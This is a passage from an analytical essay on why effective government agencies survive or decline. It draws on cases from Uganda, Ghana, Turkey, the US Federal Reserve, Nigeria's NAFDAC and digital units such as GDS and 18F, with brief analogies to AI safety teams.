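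Museveni did not go back to the close partnership of the 1990s. By 2019 the finance minister often left the governor's letters unanswered. Mutebile died in January 2022. In an October 2024 newspaper column, *Three years with no Uganda Central Bank governor*, Onyango-Obbo (2024) complained that Museveni had still not appointed a successor. He thought the president could get away with this because the economy had done well without a governor. If so, good results had weakened the case for a strong governor.

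### How far do these cases support the theory?

Abdulai concludes that effective agencies can emerge under either kind of settlement but tend to last longer where power is concentrated. Ghana's record fits, since the good period under Rawlings lasted longer than the one under Kufuor. But a ruler with few rivals can also withdraw protection with little warning, and nobody else in the country may be strong enough to object. Uganda's ruler, Idi Amin, allegedly had the central bank's governor murdered in 1972 for refusing to print money.

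Concentrated power may therefore protect an agency only while one ruler remains in power. Rwanda has had the same dominant leader since the 1990s, so we don't yet know whether its agencies would survive a succession. Ghana's central bank goes through a smaller version of that change whenever a new party takes power. Incoming governments usually press the governor to resign, whatever the law says about his term, but they have also corrected earlier failures. After the government changed in 2017, new leaders at the bank closed nine insolvent local banks that their predecessors had kept in business.

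Pressure from foreign lenders may be another reason rulers protect effective agencies. In Abdulai's account of Ghana, the agencies' good years in the 1980s coincided with large conditional loans, and those of 2001–04 with a debt relief programme that also had conditions. The pressure for reform eased around 2005, just as performance began to slip. These facts cast doubt on his argument that international support was largely constant and so cannot explain why performance rose and fell. In Uganda, too, the central bank lost its protection as foreign aid became less important.

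Even so, lenders could not protect an agency against a determined government. Ghana overspent before the 2012 election while it was in an International Monetary Fund (IMF) programme designed to prevent that. Uganda's central bank adopted a new approach to controlling inflation in July 2011 although the IMF lobbied hard against it, so local officials were not just following instructions. Outside money seems to have helped most when it rewarded rulers for something they already had reason to want. The same probably applies to a safety team that relies on a large customer or a foreign government to value its work.

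Five countries are also too few to separate the effects of power, lenders, leadership and luck. The study covered mostly the same three kinds of agency in each, so it cannot show whether a health or environmental regulator would fare the same way. The reasoning could also be circular if researchers infer that a ruler was vulnerable because he raided the central bank, then use his vulnerability to explain the raid. Uganda largely avoids this problem because the difficult election came about four years before the raid.

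This theory seems to conflict with Geddes's model. Geddes expects reform to be more likely when rivals are evenly matched, while Hickey and his colleagues expect competition between rivals to put agencies at risk. Both could be right, since Geddes explains when parties will pass a law that binds them all, and Hickey's project explains when a ruler will spare a particular agency. But Ghana's two main parties have been fairly evenly matched since the late 1990s, and they have not agreed to give up the advantages of holding office. When the IMF wanted to end all central bank lending to the government, a committee of MPs from both parties resisted because they thought a government might need the money during an election or a national crisis.

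One reason may be that Ghana's ruling party controls nearly all the patronage until it loses office, so the two parties never hold equal shares at the same time. Each may also prefer to tolerate its rival's advantage now so that it can have the same advantage later. Rival AI companies could reason similarly about a rule requiring them all to delay risky releases. Even if the rule left their relative positions unchanged, a company that expected to be ahead next year would have a reason to oppose it.

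### Insulation or outside allies?

The explanations so far depend on what a ruler wants. The sociologist Peter Evans put more weight on the agency's connections with the rest of society. In *Embedded Autonomy*, he compared predatory states such as Zaire, which took from their people and gave nothing back, with South Korea, whose government promoted industry successfully, and with Brazil and India, which fell in between. He argued that successful states combined a coherent internal organisation with close links to society. Their officials have enough discipline and common purpose to resist private demands, and know enough about private firms to design policies that work.

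Discipline and outside links each guard against a weakness in the other. An agency with no outside links may make rules that nobody can follow, and it has no allies to defend it when a minister decides to close it. If it has many links but little discipline, it may end up working for the firms it regulates. Evans was mainly interested in industrial policy, which can hardly succeed unless companies cooperate. A central bank can set interest rates without their help, so it may need fewer links.

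The Ghana Cocoa Board, a state body that markets the country's main export crop, is good evidence for the value of allies. It has worked well for long periods even though power in Ghana is widely dispersed. Abdulai attributes this partly to both parties wanting the votes of more than 800,000 cocoa-farming households. Electoral competition damaged the finance ministry, but it gave politicians a reason to look after the cocoa board because a large group of voters would notice and object if the board declined.

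Bank supervision shows the dangers of close connections. In the years before 2017, the central banks of Ghana and Uganda were worse at supervising banks than at controlling inflation. In Ghana, banks with links to politicians lent money to pay for government commitments, and the central bank kept some failing banks going. Its supervisors said their job ended when they submitted a report, and the finance minister and the president then decided whether to act. In Uganda, investigators found that some central bank officials had colluded in malpractice over the closure of private banks. Bank supervisors work closely with the businesses whose plans they may have to stop, so they are a better comparison for AI safety teams than monetary economists are.

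"Autonomy" can also mean either independence from politicians or freedom from detailed rules. *Two Faces of Autonomy*, a study of Brazilian agencies from CDDRL, a research centre at Stanford University, distinguishes between the two. The researchers expected agencies to work better with more political independence, but worse with either too many rules or too few. They also thought that an agency with little capacity might do better with less political independence, for instance if legislators could appoint qualified experts to it. An agency might therefore need different kinds of autonomy at different stages.

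*The shifting fortunes of the economic technocracy in Uganda* (Bukenya and Hickey, 2019) uses Evans's phrase more narrowly, for the finance ministry's relationship with the president's office. The ministry was influential while that relationship was good and lost much of its effectiveness when the relationship changed. An agency that relies on ties to one powerful office still depends on a patron. Allies elsewhere, like Ghana's cocoa farmers, can outlast a president, but they can protect the agency only if they can see what is happening to it. Ugandans felt the price rises of 2011 straight away, yet Mutebile did not publicly explain the central bank's part in them until 2014.

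## Does legal independence keep an agency effective?

Reformers tend to propose a statute to protect an agency from unreliable patrons. Parliament gives the agency a board, a budget and fixed terms of office, so a president who wants its money or its jobs has to break the law or change it. This gives the agency legal autonomy, but its actual autonomy, the independence it has in practice, may be larger or smaller. Uganda's central bank had been legally independent since 1993, but it still raised cash for the government before the 2011 election.

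Revenue authorities and central banks offer the best evidence on whether legal autonomy leads to autonomy in practice. Many countries have passed similar laws for each, and economists can compare the results using tax and inflation figures.

### Taking tax collection out of the ministry

A traditional tax office is a department of the finance ministry. Its staff receive civil-service pay, and a minister may be able to transfer an inspector who investigates a friend's company. A semi-autonomous revenue authority is a tax agency that the government has moved out of the ministry and given its own board, budget and pay scale. Its managers can offer accountants salaries closer to those at private firms, and can more easily dismiss staff who take bribes. Some authorities also keep a percentage of the tax they collect, so collecting more increases their budget.

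Legal independence may also build trust. Dom (2018) explains in *Semi-Autonomous Revenue Authorities in Sub-Saharan Africa* that people may avoid tax because they think the government taxes its friends lightly and its opponents heavily. A government can signal that it will stop doing this by giving up control over collection, and people may then pay more willingly.

The Uganda Revenue Authority, one of the first in Africa, opened in September 1991, when the government was collecting only about 7 per cent of GDP in tax. The authority took over the ministry's tax and customs departments and paid its staff far more than other civil servants earned. Tax revenue reached about 12 per cent of GDP by 1996–97, then stalled while complaints of corruption grew. In 2002 the government set up a judicial inquiry into the authority. Allen Kagina, who became head of the authority in 2004, made staff reapply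 for their jobs and modernised how it worked. Its reputation recovered, but tax revenue stayed near 12 per cent of GDP for most of the next decade.

The authority was legally separate from the ministry throughout the rise, the stall and the later reform, so its legal status can't explain the differences between them. The early rise is also hard to attribute to the new design, because Uganda's economy was recovering from civil war at the time and the government introduced a value added tax in 1996. High pay was probably not enough to prevent corruption either. A customs officer who can earn several months' salary by letting one container through may do so unless he expects to be caught.

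### Do revenue authorities raise more tax?

In a single country, economists can't separate an authority's effect from everything else that happened at the time, so they have compared countries with and without an authority, but they disagree about the effect.

Ebeke, Mansour and Rota-Graziosi (2016), in *The Power to Tax in Sub-Saharan Africa*, studied 41 countries from 1980 to 2010 and found that revenue authorities had a large positive effect on tax revenue, excluding taxes on natural resources. The effect grew stronger several years after adoption. They used two methods. Propensity-score matching compares countries that adopted a reform with others that seemed about equally likely to adopt it. Synthetic control tests whether a country does better after a reform than a weighted average of countries without the reform that had followed a similar path before it.

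Dom found no reliable effect in a study of 46 countries from 1980 to 2015, 21 of which had set up an authority. He noticed that tax revenue in those 21 had typically dipped about four years before the authority opened. He thinks the most likely explanation is that a revenue crisis gave donors a chance to put the reform on the agenda.

Suppose a country normally collects 14 per cent of GDP in tax, but a crisis reduces this to 12 per cent in two of the ten years before its reform. The average for those ten years is then 13.6 per cent. After the reform, revenue returns to 14 per cent, as it would have done anyway. A researcher who compares the averages before and after the reform will wrongly credit the new authority with raising revenue by 0.4 per cent of GDP.

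Dom first estimated the effect without allowing for earlier revenue, then in three other ways. The ranges below follow from the standard errors he reports.

| How Dom estimated the effect | Change in total tax revenue | Rough 95 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring earlier revenue | +9.4% | +3% to +16% |
| Allowing for the previous year's revenue | +1.1% | −3% to +5% |
| Also letting the effect differ between countries | +1.0% | −2% to +4% |
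| Using British and French aid to predict who would set up an authority | −5.8% | A third lower to a third higher |

The first result implies a gain of about 1.4 per cent of GDP for an average country in the sample, which collected 14.5 per cent of GDP. Other economists had earlier found a similar gain of 1.5 points in the first two years, but it later faded.

The fall from 9.4 to 1.1 per cent exaggerates the disagreement, because the second estimate measures the effect in a single year, given what the country collected the year before. In that model about 78 per cent of any change in revenue carries over into the next year, so a gain of 1.1 per cent every year eventually adds up to about 5 per cent (1.1 divided by 0.22). The range around this long-run figure is about −12 to +22 per cent, which includes the 9.4 per cent that Dom set out to challenge. The third estimate is stronger evidence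 against a large gain, because less revenue carries over in that model and the long-run effect is only between 1 and 2 per cent. The fourth is too imprecise to support a conclusion.

Dom's main criticism of earlier work, that it ignored what happened to revenue before the reform, also applies less clearly to Ebeke and colleagues, since synthetic control is designed to match countries on their past. But the method could still mislead if a reformer's revenue was low because of a temporary crisis while revenue in the matched countries was always low. The reformer's revenue would then recover while the others' stayed low, and the recovery would look like an effect of the authority. The two studies also measured different kinds of tax revenue over different periods. Even the founding dates are uncertain, because some countries passed the law years before the authority started work. Swaziland,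 for example, passed its law in 2008 and opened its authority in 2011.

Gbato (2021), in *Effectiveness of SARA reform in sub-Saharan Africa*, found that revenue authorities had varied effects in the short term and no advantage over ordinary tax offices in the medium term. These studies make it seem unlikely that revenue authorities reliably raise much more tax, though some may have done so. Dom points out that good and bad authorities could cancel out in the average. He had no data on how much autonomy each authority had in practice, so his result is about their legal design. An authority that a president actually left alone might do better.

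### Why did so many countries copy the design?

Some harmless snakes have the same coloured bands as a venomous species, so predators leave them alone. The development researchers Matt Andrews, Lant Pritchett and Michael Woolcock use the term "isomorphic mimicry" for something similar in government, where a state copies the outward form of a successful institution without acquiring its ability to do the work. ("Isomorphic" means having the same form.)

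A government can benefit from copying the form of an effective agency because outsiders can check the form much more easily than the work. A lender can confirm in an afternoon that a country has a revenue authority with a board and a new pay scale, but might need years to find out whether its inspectors treat taxpayers fairly. If the lender pays for the form, the government has less reason to try to improve the work, which is harder and may also annoy the government's supporters. The new building and the new law can then make the problem look solved.

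Dom's data show how much adoption depended on outside advice. Countries were more likely to adopt an authority if a larger share of their aid came from Britain, which promoted the design, and less likely if a larger share came from France, which traditionally prefers centralised administration. Both patterns held after he controlled for which European state had once ruled the country. Medium-term IMF programmes also made adoption more likely.

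Mimicry would produce this pattern, but so would the spread of good advice. To show mimicry in a particular country, a researcher would have to find that the authority never acquired the ability its form implied. Uganda's authority doesn't fit this description very well, because tax revenue rose in its first years and the trouble came later.

### Scoring the independence of a central bank

Central banks allow a sharper test, because economists have measured the independence their laws grant separately from what happens to their governors. In *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes*, Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992) assessed the central bank laws of up to 72 countries between 1950 and 1989. They scored each of 16 provisions from 0 to 1, using only the text of the law, and combined the scores into an index.

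| What the law covers | Weight in the index | Example of a top score | Example of a bottom score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The governor | 20% | A term of more than eight years | A term at the discretion of whoever appoints the governor |
| Making policy | 15% | The bank alone decides monetary policy | The bank has no say |
| Objectives | 15% | Stable prices come first, and the bank prevails if other goals conflict | The objectives do not include stable prices |
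| Lending to the government | 50% | The bank may not lend to it | The law sets no limit |

In the 1980s, West Germany's central bank had the highest score for legal independence, 0.69, and Poland's had the lowest, 0.10. The median was about a third in both industrial and developing countries, so their central banks were about equally independent on paper.

The three economists measured actual independence by counting how often each country changed its governor. A government that can replace the governor at will can choose someone who will do as it asks, and a governor who expects to leave within a year has little reason to plan beyond that. They thought turnover began to threaten independence at roughly one change every four or five years, because governors would then be serving for less time than governments.

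Argentine law gave the central bank governor a four-year term, but by custom the governor offered to resign whenever the government, or even just the finance minister, changed. Between 1950 and 1989, governors lasted about 13 months on average. Across all the countries studied, the length of the legal term explained very little of the variation in how often governors changed.

| Country, 1980s | Score for the law | Changes of governor per year | Average annual inflation (log scale) |
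|---|---|---|---|
| West Germany | 0.69 | 0.1 | 3 |
| United States | 0.48 | 0.1 | 5 |
| Turkey | 0.46 | 0.4 | 41 |
| Peru | 0.43 | 0.3 | 108 |
| Argentina | 0.40 | 1.0 | 143 |
| Japan | 0.18 | 0.3 | 3 |

(The log scale understates very high inflation. Argentina's figure means that prices roughly quadrupled each year.)

Turkey's central bank had almost as much legal independence as the American one, and Japan's had much less than either. Japan still kept inflation low, which the economists put down to a finance ministry that was unusually opposed to inflation. Across industrial countries, however, those with more legally independent central banks had less inflation. In developing countries, inflation had no detectable link to legal independence, but it was higher where governors changed more often. The economists' results imply that if a developing country with 10 per cent inflation began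 changing its governor every two years instead of every four, its inflation would rise to about 19 per cent, provided that turnover was the cause.

Inflation probably also causes turnover, since a president may dismiss a governor because prices are rising. Cukierman and colleagues found that high turnover in one decade predicted inflation in the next, and that high inflation also predicted turnover. A later study, *Inflation in Developing Countries* (2001), used data up to the 1990s and found that turnover often had no significant effect on inflation after controlling for other influences. Where it did have an effect, the result depended on including countries with high inflation. Turnover may therefore be a good way to identify disasters such as Argentina but less useful for comparing ordinary countries.

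Governor turnover can also miss failures, because a governor who always gives in to political pressure can easily keep the job. Uganda's turnover was zero when its central bank gave in before the 2011 election.

Since 1992, researchers have scored more countries over longer periods and found that central banks have become more independent in law across much of the world. Some of the most ambitious new laws were in countries that had just abandoned socialism. *Central Bank Reform, Liberalization and Inflation in Transition Economies* (Cukierman, Miller and Neyapti, 2001) scored 26 of these countries and found that their laws gave central banks more independence than rich countries' laws did in the 1980s. At first this had no visible effect on inflation, but once the countries had freed prices and trade enough, those with more independent banks had lower inflation. So a copied law may become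 useful later, when other conditions are in place.

### Turkey after 2018

After a banking crisis in 2001, Turkey's parliament passed a law that made stable prices the central bank's main objective and barred it from lending to the treasury. Inflation fell from more than 50 per cent that year to under 10 per cent by 2004. The law also gave the governor a five-year term. In July 2018, as Turkey moved to a presidential system, a decree removed this term from the law and let the president alone appoint the governor.

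President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan believes that high interest rates cause inflation, the opposite of what most economists think. In July 2019 he dismissed the central bank governor, Murat Çetinkaya, whose original term had nine months left, and said openly that Çetinkaya had refused to cut rates. The next governor, Murat Uysal, cut the main rate from 24 to 8.25 per cent within a year. The lira fell, and Erdoğan dismissed him too in November 2020. Uysal's successor, Naci Ağbal, raised the rate to 19 per cent. Erdoğan dismissed him in March 2021, a little over four months into the job and two days after the last increase, and the lira lost as much as 15 per cent of its value when markets reopened.

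Ağbal's successor, Şahap Kavcıoğlu, began to cut rates that September, although inflation was already close to 20 per cent. Inflation reached 85.5 per cent in October 2022. Few countries had inflation close to Turkey's that year, although energy prices were rising around the world. After winning re-election in May 2023, Erdoğan changed course and appointed Hafize Gaye Erkan, who raised the rate from 8.5 to 45 per cent before resigning in February 2024. By then Turkey had changed its governor five times in under five years, about as often as Argentina did in the 1980s.

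The change that made this easier would barely have shown up in an index based on laws. If a country gave its governor a five-year term and allowed dismissal only for reasons unrelated to policy, then changed the law so that the governor had no fixed term and the president could dismiss them at will, its score on the 1992 scale would fall by less than 0.07 out of 1, because the term and the dismissal rule each carry only 5 per cent of the weight. The law still made price stability the bank's main objective throughout the inflation of 2022.

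Erdoğan mostly didn't need to defy the law. By the time he dismissed Çetinkaya, the law no longer included the five-year term, and neither the courts nor parliament blocked him. In the United States, a president with similar complaints about interest rates has so far met more resistance.

### The US Federal Reserve in 2025 and 2026

The seven governors of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, serve fourteen-year terms, and the president can remove them only "for cause". No president had fired one before August 2025, when Donald Trump, who had repeatedly demanded lower interest rates, tried to dismiss Lisa Cook. He accused her of committing mortgage fraud before she joined the board. She denies it, and prosecutors had filed no charges by mid-October 2026 (Rugaber, 2026, *Lawyers for Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook say White House hearing set up*). The Justice Department also tried to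 investigate the chair, Jerome Powell, over his testimony about a building renovation, but a judge threw out its subpoenas and it later dropped the case.

On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that Cook could stay in office while she fought her dismissal in court. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) explains that a president must now give a governor notice of the charges and a chance to answer them, and that courts can review the decision. The ruling set a "substantial threshold" for what counts as cause but left open whether the accusations against Cook meet it.

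On the same day, the court ruled that Trump could fire Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission, without giving a cause. Her agency's law also protected its members, and the Supreme Court had upheld that protection in 1935. The justices now held that it was unconstitutional, and their reasoning covers many other agencies (Sherman, 2026, *Supreme Court says Fed’s Cook can keep her job for now*). They made an exception for the Federal Reserve largely because it resembles the national banks that Congress created in the country's first decades. A new agency, for AI or anything else, would find it hard to point to a similar historical model.

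The White House responded by setting up a committee of three Trump appointees to hear the case against Cook. One of them had already said there was cause to fire her. In November Cook refused to take part in the committee's December hearing, which her lawyer called "a façade designed to obscure a predetermined decision", according to ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026). She still had her seat in early December 2026, more than fifteen months after Trump first tried to remove her.

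That delay has made her seat less useful to Trump. The Democrats won control of the Senate in the November elections, and Irwin (2026), in *Trump can't pack the Fed board with allies now*, expects them to block any nominee they consider too close to the administration. Powell has also stayed on as a governor since Kevin Warsh replaced him as chair, although former chairs have usually left in recent decades. His term as governor runs until January 2028, and Trump cannot fill the seat while Powell holds it.

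### What the statute does achieve

In Cook's case, the statute works mainly by slowing the president down. He has to give a reason, hear the official's response and persuade judges, and an election may come before he finishes. The delay helps most where the courts are independent and the agency has allies who can use the time.

The law also makes interference easier to see. When a governor has a fixed term, an early dismissal is harder to pass off as routine and invites people to ask why. In Turkey, investors sold the lira within hours of Ağbal's dismissal. But such reactions don't deter a ruler who is willing to accept them. Erdoğan put up with a falling currency and very high inflation for two years, and still won the next election.

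Narrow prohibitions may work better than general promises of independence. Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti found that in industrial countries, limits on lending to the government accounted for the link between central bank law and lower inflation. The rules about governors, policy-making and objectives added nothing significant. One likely reason is that outsiders can check a central bank's accounts to see whether it has broken a lending limit, while lawyers can argue for years about what independence requires. Politicians also seem to take such limits seriously. The Ghanaian MPs would have had little reason to resist a complete ban on central bank lending if they had expected the government to ignore it.

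A statute can do much less to stop a president from ignoring an agency. Museveni got his election money without dismissing Uganda's central bank governor, so rules on dismissal would not have prevented it or made his finance minister answer the governor's letters.

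## Do effective agencies outlive their founders, and do they spread?

The Kenya Tea Development Authority (KTDA), which organised small farmers to grow tea for export, lost its patron and its leader within three years. Its head, Charles Karanja, had the trust of Kenya's first president, Jomo Kenyatta, who died in 1978. Karanja went on acting as independently as before, fell out with the politicians around the new president, Daniel arap Moi, and had to leave in February 1981. His successor had neither his drive nor his connections. Yet neither loss had a visible effect on the cost of producing a ton of tea, and in 2013 the KTDA was the second-largest tea exporter in the world.

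### What happened when the founders left

In a later chapter of her book, McDonnell follows the KTDA and other historical cases for as long as the records allow.

| Agency | When its founder or reformer left | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Salt Inspectorate, China (1913) | After about four years | Tax collection held up, then the agency declined during the war of 1937–45 |
| DASP, Brazil's civil service department (1938) | After its patron fell in 1945 | New governments cut its influence |
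| BNDE, Brazil's development bank (1952) | Its founders each ran it for a year or two in the first decade | It stayed effective for decades, then faced corruption allegations over loans made in 2003–15 |
| KTDA, Kenya (1964) | 1981 | It stayed effective, and the government privatised it in 2000 |
| NAFDAC, Nigeria (reformed from 2001) | 2008 | It stayed active, with somewhat lower public confidence |

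The Salt Inspectorate has some of the best records. Sir Richard Dane, a British official who had worked on the salt tax in India, was its first foreign head. Historians describe his successors as colourless, often ill and absorbed in regulations and figures, but revenue did not fall when he left. McDonnell attributes this to the staff, who had by then come to value Dane's way of working. She also argues that none of these agencies really depended on one person, because each leader had a close group of typically three to six senior officials with the same idea of the job. Staff find it harder to dismiss an unusual boss as an eccentric when several respected colleagues already follow him.

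This is more hopeful than Weber's account of charisma, but both agencies may have survived because powerful people still needed them. China had pledged its salt tax to repay foreign loans, so the lenders had a reason to protect the Inspectorate whoever ran it. The KTDA is a harder test because it had also lost its patron. Even so, it brought more than 100,000 small farmers into the export trade, and a new president would have had little to gain by ruining them.

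DASP had no such protection. President Getúlio Vargas created it to run examinations for government jobs that politicians had been giving to their supporters, so its work made enemies in every ministry. After he fell from power in 1945, a series of insecure governments weakened it because they wanted to hand out those jobs again. A safety team that can delay other teams' products is more like DASP than the KTDA.

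BNDE's troubles came much later. From the 1980s it took on social and urban development and state privatisations, where loans were harder to judge by technical criteria alone. Between 2003 and 2015 the bank lent at least $37.5 billion to organisations that a corruption investigation later implicated. The head of a meat company said he had paid a finance minister $61 million in bribes for subsidised loans. An agency can evidently survive several changes of leader and still decline decades later, when its work changes.

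McDonnell also checked what became of the four Ghanaian units she studied. When the governor who had backed the central bank's monetary policy unit stepped down, his successor dissolved it and moved the staff to other departments. The other three units continued under new leaders. The finance ministry's budget analysts became a larger division under one of their own senior members.

### Nigeria's drug regulator after Dora Akunyili

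Akunyili, a pharmacist and professor, dismissed about 5 per cent of NAFDAC's staff after she took over in 2001. New recruits had to pass an aptitude test run by an outside body. When an internal investigation found that her brother-in-law had taken a bribe worth several thousand dollars, she dismissed him too. The counterfeiters fought back. U.S. Consulate Lagos' *Nigerian Drug Regulator Claims Counterfeiting Success* (2007) reports that attackers wrecked the agency's Lagos laboratory in 2002, and that a bullet grazed Akunyili's head the next year.

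The usual measure of her success is a fall in the share of counterfeit medicines from 41 per cent in 2001 to 16.7 per cent in 2006. NAFDAC produced the second figure itself. According to The Pharma Letter's *Nigeria's war on fake drugs shows progress*, NAFDAC took its samples equally from four big distribution centres, so the survey could not show what village shops were selling.

Other figures from the same years are hard to reconcile with these. Pambazuka News' *Nigeria* (2005) reported that Akunyili had earlier announced a fall from nearly 70 per cent to under 10 per cent, so the result for 2006 was worse than the preliminary one. The 70 per cent figure may have been confused with the 68 per cent of medicines that NAFDAC had not registered in 2001, some of which could have been genuine. *Transparency in Nigeria's public pharmaceutical sector* (Garuba, Kohler and Huisman, 2009) cites reports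 that 40 to 50 per cent of medicines were still counterfeit in 2004. Some drug companies told the American consulate in 2007 that the true figure was 80 per cent.

These estimates differ too much to tell how large the fall was. There probably was one, since other West African countries lifted their bans on Nigerian-made medicines, which they had imposed for fear of fakes. But plenty of bad medicines remained. *Quality of Artemisinin-Based Combination Formulations for Malaria Treatment* mentions a 2008 test in south-east Nigeria in which 60 of 225 samples of older malaria drugs failed a standard test of how well a tablet dissolves. (Some of these may have been badly made rather than fake.)

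Some of Akunyili's reforms were also unwritten. In 2007, while she was still in charge, Garuba and colleagues interviewed 14 officials and others who knew the system, and judged drug registration the part most vulnerable to corruption. The agency had no written guidelines on conflicts of interest in registration or on where its officers could meet applicants. Dismissing a brother-in-law showed the staff what Akunyili would tolerate, but it left no rule for her successor to enforce. Parliament had also not passed the tougher penalties that NAFDAC proposed in 2001.

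In Akunyili's last year, 74 per cent of Nigerians rated NAFDAC effective. By 2017 this had fallen to 61 per cent, though the agency was still among the public's five highest-rated. In 2022 the World Health Organization gave it the second-highest of four grades for medicines regulators, which denotes a stable and well-functioning system. This grade is the best evidence that NAFDAC's competence outlasted Akunyili, because outside experts assessed the system itself.

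NAFDAC carried out 213 raids and opened 474 new cases in eight months, according to Premium Times' *NAFDAC records 213 raids, 474 new cases in eight months* (2026). These numbers show that the agency is busy, but they could also rise because more fake medicines are being sold. *Fake Drugs, Drinks, Foods Everywhere* (Oboh, 2026) describes traders threatening NAFDAC officers and chasing the vehicles that carry away seized goods. Traders also resisted in Akunyili's time, when they drove officers out of two large markets. NAFDAC has kept its task and much of its ability for eighteen years without her, but it is unclear whether Nigerians are buying safer medicines.

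### Reputation as a form of protection

Besides fighting dangerous opponents, Akunyili's NAFDAC ran workshops for the many small firms that sell drinking water in plastic bags. Most of these firms were willing to cooperate, and the campaign won the agency good publicity. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter has studied how a reputation of this kind can make politicians defer to an agency.

In *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001), Carpenter compared three American departments between 1862 and 1928. The Post Office and the Department of Agriculture often got Congress to adopt programmes that their own officials designed, while the Interior Department mostly did not. He concluded that an agency can do this only if its officials want something different from what politicians want, they are able to carry it out, and people outside the agency believe they can do it better than anyone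 else.

An agency's supporters also have to come from many groups. Post Office officials first tried home delivery of mail to farms on a small scale. Once farmers had it, they wanted to keep it, and so did newspapers and merchants who reached customers by post. A congressman who opposed the programme would have angered people in both parties. If all of an agency's supporters belong to one party or one industry, a new government can ignore them or may even want to antagonize them.

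Carpenter's later book, *Reputation and Power* (2010), shows that an agency can become famous for withholding approval. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve the sedative thalidomide without better evidence that it was safe. The manufacturer complained repeatedly. Doctors then discovered that the drug had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe, and in 1962 Congress gave the agency much stronger powers. People could see what Kelsey's delay had prevented because other countries had sold the drug. A safety team would get such a comparison only if a rival released a similar model that caused harm.

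Carpenter's evidence is better than a set of success stories because he includes a comparison with the Interior Department. It's still hard to separate reputation from performance, since agencies that do good work tend to have good reputations. Government digital units are a more recent test, because several did respected work and then lost their patrons.

### Digital units in Britain and the United States

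Britain's Government Digital Service (GDS) began in 2011 in the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government. The minister Francis Maude was its patron, and Mike Bracken, who came from the *Guardian* newspaper, was its founding director. GDS replaced hundreds of official websites with a single one, GOV.UK, and could block other departments' spending on new online services. Departments resented this, but Maude backed it.

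Both men left in 2015, and so did several of Bracken's senior colleagues. The government still gave GDS £450 million over the next four years, but GDS lost authority. Bracken's successor lasted less than a year, and the next head came from the Department for Work and Pensions, one of the big departments that GDS had been trying to change. Responsibility for data policy moved to another ministry in 2018, and in 2021 a new office took over digital strategy and the spending controls. Britain fell from first in the United Nations survey of online government in 2016 to eleventh in 2022, partly because other countries improved.

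Part of the decline came from Verify, a troubled identity-checking service that GDS had begun before Maude and Bracken left. GDS expected Verify to have 25 million users by 2020, but it had fewer than 4 million in early 2019. In January 2025 a new government announced that it would merge the separate offices back into a larger GDS, in the same department that houses AISI. GDS had survived for ten years after its founders left, but for much of that time it lacked the powers that had made it effective.

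The United States set up two similar units in 2014. One, the US Digital Service, was part of the White House and grew out of the rescue of HealthCare.gov, the government's health insurance website. The other, 18F, was part of the General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal buildings and purchasing. By its tenth anniversary, 18F had completed 455 projects for 34 agencies, according to GSA. Both units survived two changes of president and Donald Trump's first term.

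On the first day of his second term, Trump renamed the Digital Service the US DOGE Service and made it part of Elon Musk's campaign to cut government. The new administration dismissed about 40 of the service's staff within a month, and 21 more resigned in protest. The Digital Service survived as an organisation but lost its original purpose. Its office, budget and working relationships with agencies across the government made it useful to people with quite different aims.

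The GSA closed 18F. About a month earlier, Musk had posted that it was "deleted", according to Federal News Network's *After rocky history, GSA shuts down 18F office* (2025). Nextgov's *GSA eliminates 18F* (2025) reports that a GSA director emailed the staff of about 90 at 1 a.m. on a Saturday to say the unit was "non-critical". 18F had not been a complete success, as audits in earlier years had criticised its management and security.

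None of the three units had a law of its own, so legal protection can't explain why GDS lasted longest. Carpenter's theory explains it better. Millions of people use GOV.UK, and a minister who let it fail would soon face complaints. 18F mostly worked for other agencies, so few citizens knew its name. Eaves and Hartley (2025) write in *Learning From the Legacy of 18F* that it was perhaps best known for helping to build a free tax-filing website. Some companies that sell tax software opposed that project. But it may matter more that no British government in those years tried to cut the civil service as fast as the Trump administration did.

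### How long should a group expect to last?

A group's expected life is the average time between its patrons' departures divided by the chance that a departure ends the group. As an illustration, suppose a patron leaves every three years on average and each departure has a one-in-two chance of ending the group. The group will end at the second departure on average, so its expected life is about six years.

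| Chance that a departure ends the group | Expected life | Chance of lasting ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 6 years | 19% |
| 1 in 4 | 12 years | 43% |
| 1 in 10 | 30 years | 72% |

(The last column assumes that a patron is equally likely to leave at any time.)

Leonard suggests ten years, roughly one political cycle, as the minimum for a true pocket. A group in the first row of the table has less than a one-in-five chance of lasting that long. Either keeping each patron for six years or halving the chance of collapse would double its expected life. The group probably has more control over the chance of collapse, since it can write down its methods and find allies outside its patron's circle, but it can seldom decide when a minister or chief executive leaves.

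The risk may also fall as a group gets older. If the first departure has a 50% chance of ending a group and each later one has a 10% chance, the group's expected life is 18 years. Half of such groups end at the first departure, after an average of three years, and the rest last an average of 30 years more. The US Navy's nuclear propulsion office, which has outlasted its founder by more than forty years, might be one of these longer-lived groups.

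Nobody has good figures for this calculation, because researchers mostly chose agencies that had already succeeded. Of 100 groups like those in the first row of the table, about 19 would remain after ten years, and a researcher who visited them would find devoted leaders and proud staff. The other 81 may have had equally devoted leaders, but the researcher would not get to interview them. The researcher could easily conclude that devotion makes groups last, even if the survivors were only lucky.

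McDonnell warns that her cases can show which outcomes are possible but not how likely they are. Her follow-up of the four Ghanaian units is slightly better evidence of likelihood, because she had picked them before she knew what would happen to them. One of the four ended, but with so few units, the true chance of a unit ending could be anywhere from about 1 to 80 per cent.

Studies that don't select agencies for their success tend to find worse outcomes. Roll, for instance, studied executive agencies as a type of reform and reported a honeymoon followed by decline. The average safety team may therefore have worse prospects than the famous agencies suggest.

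### Do effective agencies improve the rest of the state?

A pocket that merely survives leaves most of the government unchanged. Roll considered three ways a pocket might change its surroundings: politicians or the public could see its success and demand the same elsewhere, officials in other agencies could choose to copy it, or its staff could move to other agencies and take their habits with them. He thought all three were unlikely in most African countries, and his answer to whether pockets could transform the public sector was "a qualified 'no'".

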